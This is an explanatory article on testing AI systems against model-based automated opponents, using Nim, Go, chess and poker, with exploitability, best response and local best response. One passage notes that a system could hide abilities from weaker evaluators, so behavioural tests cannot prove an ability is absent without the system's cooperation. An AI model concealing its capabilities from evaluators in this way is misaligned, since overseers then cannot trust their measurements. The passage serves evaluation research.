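# When an AI system can be tested against a model-based automated opponent, and when it cannot

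## What a model-based automated opponent is

A model-based automated opponent is a computer program that tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system by competing against it. The program uses a domain model, which is an explicit, computable account of which moves are allowed, what they lead to and how the result is scored. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a few pages and a chess engine can calculate with them, so anyone can test how well a new AI system plays by setting the engine against it and counting the results. Nobody can test an AI marriage counsellor this way, because no one has written down which remarks a couple could make at a given point in a session, how each remark changes the marriage, or what would count as a win against the counsellor.

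The system under test is the AI system whose competence someone wants to evaluate. The competence claim is the statement that the evaluation should support or refute, such as "plays sound chess" or "gives competent couple therapy".

Researchers mostly test AI counsellors by asking people to judge their replies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) showed 830 people replies to 18 short descriptions of couples in difficulty, some written by therapists and some by ChatGPT. They could rarely tell which was which, and generally rated ChatGPT's replies higher on principles of good therapy. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) gave 12 experienced supervisors the transcript of one session between a volunteer and a GPT-based relationship therapist, without telling them that the therapist was a machine. The supervisors rated it moderately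 competent and took it for a beginner with fewer than 500 hours of practice. Both results rest on readers' opinions of a text, and neither method could be used to search for the client with whom the counsellor would have performed worst.

### Three kinds of behavioural evaluation

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) sorts tests that examine only a system's behaviour, not its code, into three kinds. In human discrimination, people judge the system or compare it with people. Examples are the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and must tell a machine from a human, and both counselling studies. A problem benchmark is a collection of problems on which the system earns a score. In peer confrontation, the system plays matches against other players. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, lists much the same ways to evaluate AI. A model-based automated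 opponent is a form of peer confrontation in which someone has built or chosen the peer for the test.

In all three, someone has to turn many results into one figure. Let π be the system, M the set of problems, μ one problem, and R(π, μ) the system's score on it. E marks an expected value, since scores can vary from one attempt to the next. Hernández-Orallo's average-case performance weights each problem by its probability p(μ):

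Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all μ in M

Worst-case performance keeps only the lowest expected score:

Φmin(π, M) = min E[R(π, μ)], taken over all μ in M

In peer confrontation, opponents take the place of problems in M. The two formulas can then rank the same players in opposite orders. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) played 43 programs from old programming competitions against one another in matches of 1,000 throws, adding a point for each win and subtracting one for each loss. Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match and Shofar averaged 152. But against each program's toughest opponent among the 43, Phasenbott lost 112 points and Shofar lost only 17.

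Most published work on AI evaluation reports averages. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a little over 125 papers and placed 72 of them in the benchmarking tradition, which typically aggregates scores over a test set. It placed 13 in safety "evals" and 10 in a style of testing derived from software verification, the two traditions that look for extreme results.

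Even the worst-case formula takes the minimum only over the opponents listed in M, so it misses any damaging opponent left off the list. A model-based automated opponent has the advantage that nobody has to list its lines of play in advance. It computes its moves against the system under test using the domain model, often together with a model of the system itself.

### How it differs from other testers

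A fixed test set does not change in response to the system being tested. With a set of 500 chess puzzles, every system gets the same positions, and one that makes mistakes in rook endings gets no extra rook endings. Burden and colleagues add that published test sets can leak into training data, and that repeated testing on one set rewards systems tuned to it.

Human testers can follow up a weakness, and they may think of things that no program looks for. But they often lack a rule for deciding whether they have succeeded. According to Burden and colleagues, red-teaming, where people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful output, typically has no objective reference for the answers, so people have to judge the results. People are also slow, whereas an engine can play ten thousand games from the same opening.

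An AI judge is a language model that grades a system's output without acting as its opponent. *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025) separates the two roles in its test of a counselling system. GPT-4o, a language model, played clients drawn from 260 real profiles, for at least 35 turns each, and then marked the conversations in the role of a strict supervisor. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites findings that changing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, and that judges favour systems whose mistakes resemble their own.

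The simulated client comes closer to an opponent. It is a simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the human in a conversation. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which starts from a profile taken from real counselling sessions and moves through the conversation in stages. But the profile is not a domain model, because it doesn't explicitly describe how each remark affects a client. It therefore can't be used to calculate which of the client's possible replies would most expose the counsellor's weaknesses.

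The remaining kind of opponent is a rival system of unknown strength. If one chess-playing language model beats another in 60 games out of 100, the result ranks the two but doesn't show whether either plays well. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that match results give only a relative ranking, and that the order can depend on which other players are in the pool.

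### Yardstick opponents and exploiters

Testers can use an automated opponent as either a yardstick or an exploiter. A yardstick has a known strength, so testers can use it to measure how strong the system is. Testers fit an exploiter to one particular system to find out how badly that system can do.

Timbers and colleagues trained a Go program with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself, and tested it against both established Go programs and an exploiter trained to beat it. The program won every game against the established programs, Pachi and GNU Go. To train the exploiter, they froze the original program so that it no longer learned, and treated it as part of the environment. A second program then learned which moves pay off in that environment by trial and error, helped by looking ahead. It learned to beat the frozen program reliably, however much search they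 allowed the frozen program before each move.

Such training depends on the opponent's access to the system under test, which may include its moves, its move probabilities, answers to repeated queries or its internals. Here the exploiter could use the Go program's move probabilities when looking ahead in the game.

A system can therefore have a perfect record against yardsticks despite a serious weakness, and the weakness can even be the reason for that record. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in games with hidden information, evaluation against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' quirks and can be exploited themselves. Hernández-Orallo had earlier raised a related worry that developers can prepare their systems for any well-known standard opponent.

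### Best response and exploitability

The ideal exploiter would play the best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed strategy. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(s, t) for the average payoff to the system when it plays strategy s and its opponent plays t, and v for the value of the game, which is the payoff that perfect play guarantees. The best response b(s) is the t that makes u(s, t) as small as possible. Exploitability is the shortfall against perfect play:

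exploitability(s) = v − u(s, b(s))

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1, a draw scores 0, and v is 0. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

- Against "always paper", the player loses with rock, draws with paper and wins with scissors: ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 1 = −0.25.
- Against "always rock": ½ · 0 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · (−1) = 0.
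- Against "always scissors": ½ · 1 + ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · 0 = +0.25.

"Always paper" is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. Against the uniform player, who picks each option a third of the time, the result is the average of the three lines above, which is zero. Nobody can exploit the uniform player, but it is useless for finding this fault, and it breaks even against "always rock" too.

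Perfect play is also poor at exposing weaknesses in richer games, though not always to the same degree. When Timbers and colleagues matched a near-perfect strategy against a poor one in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game small enough for exact calculation, the near-perfect strategy won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the figure was 87%. A tester who wants to know how badly a system can do should therefore build an exploiter, even if a near-perfect player is already available.

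*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* defines exploitability for a pair of strategies as the average amount each player could gain by switching to a best response. Two half-rock players facing each other could each gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the average is also 0.25. The average is zero exactly when neither player could gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A computable best response can also be used to grade single moves. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) has language-model agents state what they believe about the hidden part of a game, then checks each move against the best response to that stated belief.

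In games like chess, exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong program with one losing line from a program that always resigns. Both lose to their best response, so both count as maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues propose also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. For large games, an imperfect exploiter therefore has to stand in for the best response, and its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability.

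### Found and unfound weaknesses

When an opponent beats the system by legal moves, the weakness exists. This holds even if the opponent is untrusted or plays badly, because anyone can replay the game and apply the outcome rule, which decides success or failure without anyone's judgement. Where chance plays a part, a single win may be luck, so the tester needs an average over many games. Picking the largest of many such averages can still overstate the weakness. Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of about 9 points a match for the uniform rock-paper-scissors player, whose true exploitability is zero, and attributed it partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates.

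How much a proven weakness matters depends on what the system is claimed to do well. The exploiter in Go beat the AlphaZero program because of how computer Go environments usually score a finished game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. The defeats refute the claim that the program plays sound Go under that scoring, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that it plays sound Go as people play it.

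A failed search for weaknesses is harder to interpret than a successful one. Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against their own AlphaZero-style chess program. The exploiter beat an early version, but no version from 100,000 training batches onwards. They suggest that it never won a game by chance, so it had nothing to learn from. The chess program still had weaknesses, since with its full search it could not beat the standard engine Stockfish above level 5. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more ambiguous result for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. Solly had probably become sounder, but the same numbers would appear if its remaining mistakes had become harder for this sort of exploiter to learn.

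Testers can roughly estimate how much an exploiter misses by trying it where a more accurate figure is available for comparison. Against two weak strategies in Leduc poker, the learned exploiter of Timbers and colleagues found 86% and 93% of the exact value. In rock-paper-scissors, the most damaging of the 43 ready-made programs won on average 75% as much as specially trained exploiters, which may also have missed something.

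Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a failed search changes the odds that a system is flawed. Let q₁ be the probability that the search succeeds against a flawed system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One failed search multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth. If both are 0.9, the odds do not change, despite the high success rate. Undirected testing for rare faults also changes the odds little. If a flawed system fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, then 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds by only 0.77.

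Kaur's numbers also show that the asymmetry is limited. One failure proves that a weakness exists, but a clean record can be stronger evidence about how often a system fails. For example, 520 clean answers are stronger evidence than one failure if the flawed system would fail once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one once in 200.

### Competence relative to a tester

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that a claim about a model's capability has meaning only relative to a stated evaluator. They borrow their definition from the theory of random numbers, in which a coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors on the coin and a fast computer.

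Their evaluator e puts a series of questions to a model g, and may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. At the end it accepts g as the genuine capability μ or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is

dist(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|

If the expected scores of the model and the real thing differ by at most a small threshold ε, the evaluator cannot distinguish them, though a stronger evaluator might. The uniform rock-paper-scissors player is an extreme case because every strategy has the same expected score against it, so the score cannot distinguish between any players. Murty and colleagues conclude that developers who put more resources into a model should also put more into its evaluator. They also hold that an evaluator derived from a model cannot support a claim about that model's capability.

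Mahran develops the related idea that a system can hide the distinctions it draws beyond those its evaluator can draw, provided it can also draw all of the evaluator's. For example, a chess system that copies a weaker player exactly will look like that player to any opponent that sees only its moves. Behavioural tests can therefore show that an ability is present, but they cannot show that it is absent unless the system cooperates.

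The definition of pseudointelligence assumes that a genuine capability μ is available for comparison. In chess, the rules determine, at least in principle, which moves are sound. For couple therapy, an evaluator would have to rely instead on samples of what good therapists say, and participants in the study by Hatch and colleagues generally preferred ChatGPT's replies to such samples.

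## How to check whether a domain allows such an opponent

Before building a model-based automated opponent, a tester needs to know whether the domain permits one. Six questions settle this:

1. Can a program tell allowed moves from forbidden ones?
2. Can it compute what a move leads to?
3. Is there an outcome rule?
4. Can search reach informative positions at a bearable cost?
5. Does the tester have enough access to the system under test?
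6. Would a loss count against the competence claim?

This list combines ideas from several sources and is not an established standard. The questions about moves, consequences, outcomes and search reflect what game programs and safety simulators need to run. The question about access draws on work on outside evaluation of AI models, and the question about the claim draws on auditing.

### Nim, where every answer is yes

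Nim is a two-player game played with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player picks one heap and takes one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, Bouton (1901) named the game and proved which positions are winning.

Bouton's rule uses binary notation, which writes each number as a sum of 1s, 2s, 4s and so on. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it gives:

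| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every column holds an even number of 1s, the position is a "safe combination", and the player who has just left it can win. Here the middle column holds an odd number of 1s. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column, so to win, the player has to change it from 011 to 001 by taking two counters, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. This is the only one of the twelve legal first moves that wins.

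The same calculation can be written with the binary sum ⊕, which adds the columns without carrying. Here 3 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 5 = 2, so the heap of 3 becomes 3 ⊕ 2 = 1. The same step would turn the 4 into a 6 and the 5 into a 7, but heaps cannot grow.

Any move from a safe combination changes exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. From any other position, a player can find the leftmost odd column, choose a heap with a 1 there, change that 1 to 0, and set the digits to its right so that every column becomes even. This always shrinks the heap. A player who has once left a safe combination can therefore leave one after every later turn, and the last safe combination is the empty table.

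Bouton's guarantee holds only for a player who makes no mistakes. Suppose the system under test starts from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 and correctly leaves 1, 4 and 5. A perfect opponent can no longer force a win, but it can prolong the game. It takes the single counter, so the system has to cut the 5 to a 4. The opponent then takes one counter at a time, and the system has to make the two heaps equal again each time. Before its forced last move, the system faces five positions, including the first, that each have only one winning move. If it makes a mistake in any of them, the opponent leaves a safe combination on every turn and wins. A system that errs on 5% of such moves would win only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of these games.

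Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, ran a test of this kind on nine language models. The models played Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, in the variant where taking the last counter loses. The second player can force a win from this starting position. Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and moved second in half of them, so it could win at most 50. Six models won all 50. GPT-5 nano, a small model, played correctly in 95.5% of the positions where the choice mattered and won 44 games.

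### Can a program tell allowed moves from forbidden ones?

You can check whether a domain allows such an opponent by writing a function that lists the legal moves in any position, then comparing its lists with records of real play. For Nim, the function takes one or two lines of code.

If the rules instead told players to take "a reasonable number" of counters, a programmer might read this as one counter per turn. A game starting from piles of 3, 4 and 5 would then last exactly twelve turns, and the first player would always lose. With a limit of two counters per turn, the first player could win by reducing the 5 to 4 or the 4 to 2, but the old winning move of reducing the 3 to 1 would lose. An opponent built on the wrong reading would punish sound moves, and nobody could tell from the results whether the system or the programmer had made the mistake.

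The tester also needs a policy for illegal moves by the system being tested. In tic-tac-toe, Rada and Lisý stopped 23 of GPT-OSS 120B's 100 games against one opponent because the model gave an illegal or unreadable move. They reported these games separately from losses. A tester who counts them as losses is testing both whether the model can follow the rules and how well it plays.

Where no rulebook exists, the tester can impose limits. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes one such approach for driving, in which the search penalises simulated drivers who break traffic laws. The results then cover only behaviour within the chosen limits. A tester who restricted a simulated customer to a fixed list of twenty requests, for example, would learn only how the system handles those twenty.

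### Can it compute what a move leads to?

In Nim, calculating the next state takes one subtraction. For physical systems, Corso and colleagues write the next state of the environment as s′ = f(s, x), where s is the current state and x is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's turn. A tester can check f by feeding it recorded situations and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

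Without a function that predicts the result of an action, an opponent cannot look ahead and can only try actions on the real system and observe what happens. A simulator can stand in for exact rules, but its errors may produce failures that would never happen outside it.

Chance does not prevent the calculation, since the function can return probabilities, as it does when a dealer turns over a card. Hidden information causes more trouble. Suppose a player sees heaps of 3 and 4 and knows that a covered third heap holds between 1 and 7 counters. The winning move depends entirely on the covered heap:

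| Covered heap | Winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 2 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | remove the 4 |
| 4 | remove the 3 |
| 5 | 3 to 1 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 |
| 7 | none |

Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games* that covering even a small part of a Nim position can remove all correlation between the visible part and who is winning. A partly covered chess or Go board would usually still give some indication.

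A program can still play the covered game well if it knows how likely each heap size is. It then has to choose one move for all the positions that look the same to it, so the search takes more computation. Poker programs face this problem in every hand. The tester could avoid the extra computation by letting the opponent look under the cover, but then a loss would no longer show that the system had played badly with the information it had.

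### Is there an outcome rule?

To find out, a tester can give two people the record of the same finished game and see whether they independently reach the same result. Aviation has an outcome rule for near mid-air collisions. Corso and colleagues state the requirement as a formula:

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft in feet, □ means "at all times", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, the aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, which anyone with the flight record can check.

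The rule has to be exact, because a small change to it can change the best move. In Nim with heaps of 1 and 2, the player to move should take one counter from the heap of 2 if taking the last counter wins, but the whole heap of 2 if taking the last counter loses.

If a judge awards the game to whoever "showed the better understanding of Nim", the binary sum no longer identifies winning moves, and the opponent has nothing to calculate towards. If the judge is a language model that the opponent can consult, the opponent can search again, but it will search for whatever that model rewards. Rada and Lisý criticise benchmarks with such judges for failing to distinguish good reasoning from plausible text. A win may therefore reflect the judge's preferences more than the system's ability.

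Testers can sometimes get an outcome rule by narrowing the claim. Corso and colleagues distinguish a safety property (some bad event never happens) from a liveness property (some good event eventually happens). One recorded collision refutes the safety claim "avoids collisions", but no finite record can refute the liveness claim "eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still get there. If the claim includes a deadline, such as reaching the destination within 100 seconds, a single record can refute it.

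### Can search reach informative positions at a bearable cost?

A position is informative if the system's choice there can change the result. Rada and Lisý left out positions in which every legal move was equally good, since these cannot separate strong play from weak. Starting positions matter for the same reason. A system that moves first from 1, 3, 5 and 7 loses to a perfect opponent however well it plays, so half of Rada and Lisý's games against that opponent could not reveal mistakes.

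In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only 120 positions can occur, and a computer can examine them all. Checkers has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues kept dozens of computers working on it almost continuously from 1989, and announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Even a flawless player therefore cannot beat the computer (IEEE Spectrum, *Checkers Solved*, 2007). This helps testers, because a system that starts from the opening position and loses to the perfect program must have made a mistake.

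The consequences of a mistake can take a long time to appear. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts a 1990 game between the checkers program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook made a mistake on its tenth move, and Tinsley immediately told its developers they would regret it. Chinook's search did not detect that the game was lost until 26 moves later. An opponent that looked no further ahead than Chinook could have exploited that error only by chance.

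Even so, an incomplete search is often enough. Rada and Lisý tested three of the stronger models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, at Connect Four. The opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position, partly at random, and favours moves that turn out well. It ran 5,000 simulations per move. The models won none of their 30 games, though they moved first in half and the first player can force a win. They lasted 10.3 moves on average, while perfect play by both sides takes at least 20 moves each.

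An imperfect opponent can also distinguish between systems that a perfect one cannot. Against the perfect Nim opponent, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won all 50 of the games they could win. Against a tree search limited to 1,000 simulations, GPT-5.4 won 86 of 100 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100. The tree search sometimes made mistakes in winning positions, and Gemini was better at exploiting them.

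Search also needs some sign of progress. The chess exploiter built by Timbers and colleagues probably failed because it had none. Corso and colleagues note that collision testing usually addresses this by minimising the miss distance, which is how close two vehicles came. This distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful trip.

A tester can estimate how much computation a full search will need by solving small versions of the problem and measuring how fast the computation grows. In the Nim games that Zhou and Riis studied, with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, five heaps allow 3,840 positions, six allow 46,080 and seven allow 645,120. When full search would take too much computation, testers can use shortcuts such as local best response in poker, which looks only a little way ahead, or train an exploiter, as in Go.

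### Does the tester have enough access?

A yardstick opponent needs only the system's moves, while an exploiter usually needs more. Hernández-Orallo notes that some results about games hold against any opponent, while others require knowing the other player's algorithm. Bouton's rule holds against any opponent, but a best response depends on the particular system, so constructing one requires finding out what the system would do in positions it has not yet reached.

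Take a system that errs 5% of the time when it faces heaps of 1, 4 and 2. How easily a tester can discover this depends on the access:

- **Moves in ordinary games.** The tester has to wait until a game happens to reach 1, 4 and 2, which depends partly on the system's own moves.
- **Repeated queries.** The tester can set up the position at will. It takes 59 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and about 475 to estimate the error rate with a standard error of one percentage point.
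- **Move probabilities.** One query returns the figure of 5%.
- **Internals.** The tester can also inspect the calculations behind the move, and use them to guess which other positions will cause trouble.

Auditors use a similar scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system operates, such as its sampling probabilities or written reasoning. White-box access adds the full weights, activations (the network's intermediate calculations) and architecture. Separately, outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, training data and internal test results.

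*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI companies have a reason for caution, because outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues also stress stable access to the same version, which matters here because an exploiter fitted to one version of a model may find no flaws in a later one.

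A tester with full access to a system may still be unable to analyze it fully. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its workings are unknown or too complex to reason about, and they include large neural networks even when the tester has the weights. Even with poor access, a tester can still use a yardstick opponent and count the results.

### Would a loss count against the competence claim?

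*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as comparing evidence with a stated claim, a scope and criteria for support. In its example, the claim is that an image classifier maintains a required accuracy under a specified kind of noise. A failure under a different kind of noise would not disprove that claim.

The practical check for an automated opponent is whether a fully competent player with the same information would have lost from the same position. In Nim, this can be calculated. A system that has to move from heaps of 1, 4 and 5 will lose to a perfect opponent, so the loss should not count against it. In driving, the check may require an investigation, since another driver can cause a crash that no car could avoid.

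Zhou and Riis distinguish two claims that testers easily confuse. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the player to move has a winning move in 102 of the 120 possible positions. A system that moves first and never errs can meet only 41 of those 102, whatever its opponent does. Games from the standard start therefore can't test its play in the other 61, so to test the expert claim, the tester has to start games from those positions as well.

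The wording of the game can matter too. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a contest in which players claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The possible lines of play are identical, so the same perfect opponent still works. In a version with every number raised by 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the best choice 99% of the time, although only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries named tic-tac-toe. It made the best choice only 70% of the time when the same puzzle was framed as a story about jumping across a river, compared with 96% on the ordinary board. The lower score is evidence against the claim that the model can work out good play from any statement of the rules, but not against the claim that it plays tic-tac-toe well.

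If the test doesn't match the claim well, no technical fix can make up for it, and the tester can only narrow the claim. For example, a bargaining game with fixed payoffs may satisfy every other condition, but a loss in it shows that the system played that game poorly. It shows much less about how the system would negotiate a salary.

### Domain knowledge and machine learning

Deep knowledge of a domain supplies the legal moves, their consequences and the outcome rule, which any opponent needs to run. It also supplies shortcuts for the search. A program that uses Bouton's rule can evaluate a seven-heap position by adding seven binary numbers, without searching any of the 645,120 positions. Chinook had databases with perfect information about every checkers position with eight pieces or fewer, and Plaat credits them with much of the program's strength.

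One objection is that machine learning has made such knowledge unnecessary, and Go is the best evidence for this. Programmers had the exact rules from the beginning, but Plaat reports that programs built like chess programs played no better than a middling amateur. Then in 2016 AlphaGo, which combined learned judgement with tree search, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games or advice on strategy.

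AlphaZero learned its strategy, but it started with a model of the domain, namely the rules of the game. As Zhou and Riis explain, the program plays against itself by choosing among legal moves, and after each game it labels the positions as won or lost according to the result. It could not generate games without a list of legal moves, or label positions without a rule for deciding the outcome.

Learning can also miss a strategy that people find easy. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and checked its judgement against Bouton's binary-sum rule. With five heaps, it learned to tell won from lost positions with 90% accuracy. With six heaps the accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was about 50%, which is chance. Yet the seven-heap program had gained rating points against its own earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training. Without Bouton's rule, the researchers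 might have thought it was mastering the game. The result shows that a learned opponent can be much weaker than its rating suggests. It does not show that larger systems would fail, because Zhou and Riis used small networks and only eight processors.

A more ambitious proposal is to have a machine write the domain model. Rada and Lisý mention Code World Models, a method in which a language model writes a game's rules as executable code and a planning program searches that code. This can save a programmer time when the domain has rules to check the code against, but couple therapy has none. Similarly, a program trained on past court decisions could predict how a judge will rule, but an opponent that searched against it would find arguments that change the prediction, and those arguments might not change the ruling.

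### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

A domain allows an **exact opponent** when its moves, their consequences and the outcome rule are known exactly, and a full search or a theorem covers the positions that matter. The tester can then build a perfect player. If the game is also small enough and the system's move probabilities are available, the tester can compute the system's exploitability exactly. Nim and tic-tac-toe allow an exact opponent, and so does checkers, but only for perfect play from the opening position.

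**Opponent giving a bound.** The rules are exact but the search is incomplete, so the opponent's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

An **approximate opponent** relies on a simulator or an assumption about behaviour instead of computing exact consequences. The tester has to confirm each failure outside the simulator before treating it as real.

**No opponent.** The moves, the consequences or the outcome rule are missing, and no acceptable substitute exists.

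Access to the system being tested depends more on its owner than on the domain, so the table below leaves it out. With poor access, the tester may get only a bound instead of an exact result, or only a standard for comparison.

Customer service and legal judgement both fail this check, for different reasons. A customer can write anything, and no one can calculate how a reply will affect the customer's mood or loyalty. Rules can settle some outcomes, such as whether the system paid a refund that company policy forbids. A simulated user can play the customer, but it is not a domain model. In law, procedure restricts what the parties may file but puts few limits on their arguments, and the result is a judge's ruling, as in the version of Nim in which a judge picks the winner.

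| Domain | Allowed moves | Consequences | Outcome rule | Search | Does a loss count? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Exact | Exact, with known card probabilities | Chips won | Complete only in small variants | Yes, averaged over many hands | Bound; exact in miniature games |
| Chess | Exact | Exact | Checkmate and the drawing rules | Complete only with few pieces left | Yes, from a sound position | Bound; exact in endings with up to seven pieces |
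| Go | Exact | Exact | Score under a stated scoring system | Incomplete | Yes, under that scoring | Bound |
| Aircraft | Limits set by the tester | Simulator | Minimum separation | Incomplete | Yes, if the system could have avoided it | Approximate |
| Driving | Limits set by the tester, such as traffic law | Simulator, including other drivers' behaviour | Collision | Incomplete | Only if the car could have avoided it | Approximate |
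| Customer service | Any message | Unknown | Only for parts of the job | No basis for it | Only against a claim about those parts | None for the whole job |
| Legal judgement | Almost any argument | Unknown | None; a judge decides | No basis for it | Depends on the judge | None |

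## Opponents built from exact rules: no-limit poker

Poker has rules as exact as Nim's, but each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Researchers have mostly used two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. One player posts a forced bet called the big blind, the other posts half as much, and each receives two private cards. Four rounds of betting follow. Three shared cards appear face up before the second round, and one more before each of the last two. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call (match the opponent's bet, or check if there is none), or raise by any amount up to all remaining chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. The players swap seats after every hand, and in the usual research format both start each hand with 200 big blinds.

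Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that a perfect player who gets both seats cannot lose on average. The value of the game is therefore zero, and a bot's exploitability is the amount that the best response to it would win.

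### Why limit hold'em allows an exact figure

In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size, so a player never has more than three options. The game has about 10^14 decision points. In the no-limit game a player can have thousands of options on a single turn, and *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) puts the number of decision points at over 10^160.

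To compute an exact best response, a program starts at the end of each possible hand, where the rules fix the payoff, and works backwards. At each of its own decision points, it picks the move with the highest average payoff across all the cards the tested bot might hold, weighted by how likely the bot was to reach that point with them. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that one pass through the game is enough because the bot's strategy is fixed. Finding a perfect strategy takes many passes, since both sides keep adjusting to each other.

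A computer that processes a billion decision points a second would take about 28 hours to go through limit hold'em once, and more than 10^143 years to go through the no-limit game.

Lisý and Bowling credit exact measurement of exploitability with much of the progress in limit hold'em, which the program Cepheus essentially solved in 2015 after more than 900 processor-years of computation. Moravčík and colleagues report no discernible relationship in limit hold'em between how well programs do against each other and how exploitable they are, yet developers of no-limit programs had only match results to judge their programs by.

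### Local best response, step by step

Lisý and Bowling addressed this problem with local best response (LBR), an exploiter that plays ordinary hands against the bot and looks one move ahead. LBR requires the bot to supply, for any betting history and shared cards, the probabilities that it would fold, call or raise with each pair of private cards it could hold.

LBR begins with a list of those pairs. A 52-card deck makes 1,326 of them. LBR removes every pair that contains either of its own two cards and treats the remaining 1,225 as equally likely.

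Each time the bot acts, LBR updates the list by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability π(h) of each pair h by σ(s, h, a), the probability that the bot would take action a in situation s with that pair, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π(h) ← π(h) · σ(s, h, a)

Suppose the bot could have only two hands, a pair of aces or a seven-two, and both were equally likely. The bot raises, and its strategy is to raise 80% of the time with the aces and 20% with the seven-two. Multiplying each of these by the hand's initial probability of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.1, so after rescaling, the aces have a probability of 0.8. These probabilities are exact because LBR calculates them from the bot's own strategy.

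Next, LBR calculates w, its chance of winning if the hand goes to the end with no more betting. It deals every possible combination of the remaining shared cards and averages over the bot's possible pairs of private cards.

Finally, it compares its options. Folding is worth 0, since chips already in the pot are gone. Calling wins the pot with probability w and otherwise costs the amount owed:

call = w · pot − (1 − w) · owed

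For a bet of size b, LBR asks how the bot would respond with each pair. This gives the probability f that the bot folds, and a new chance of winning, w′, against the pairs with which it would stay in:

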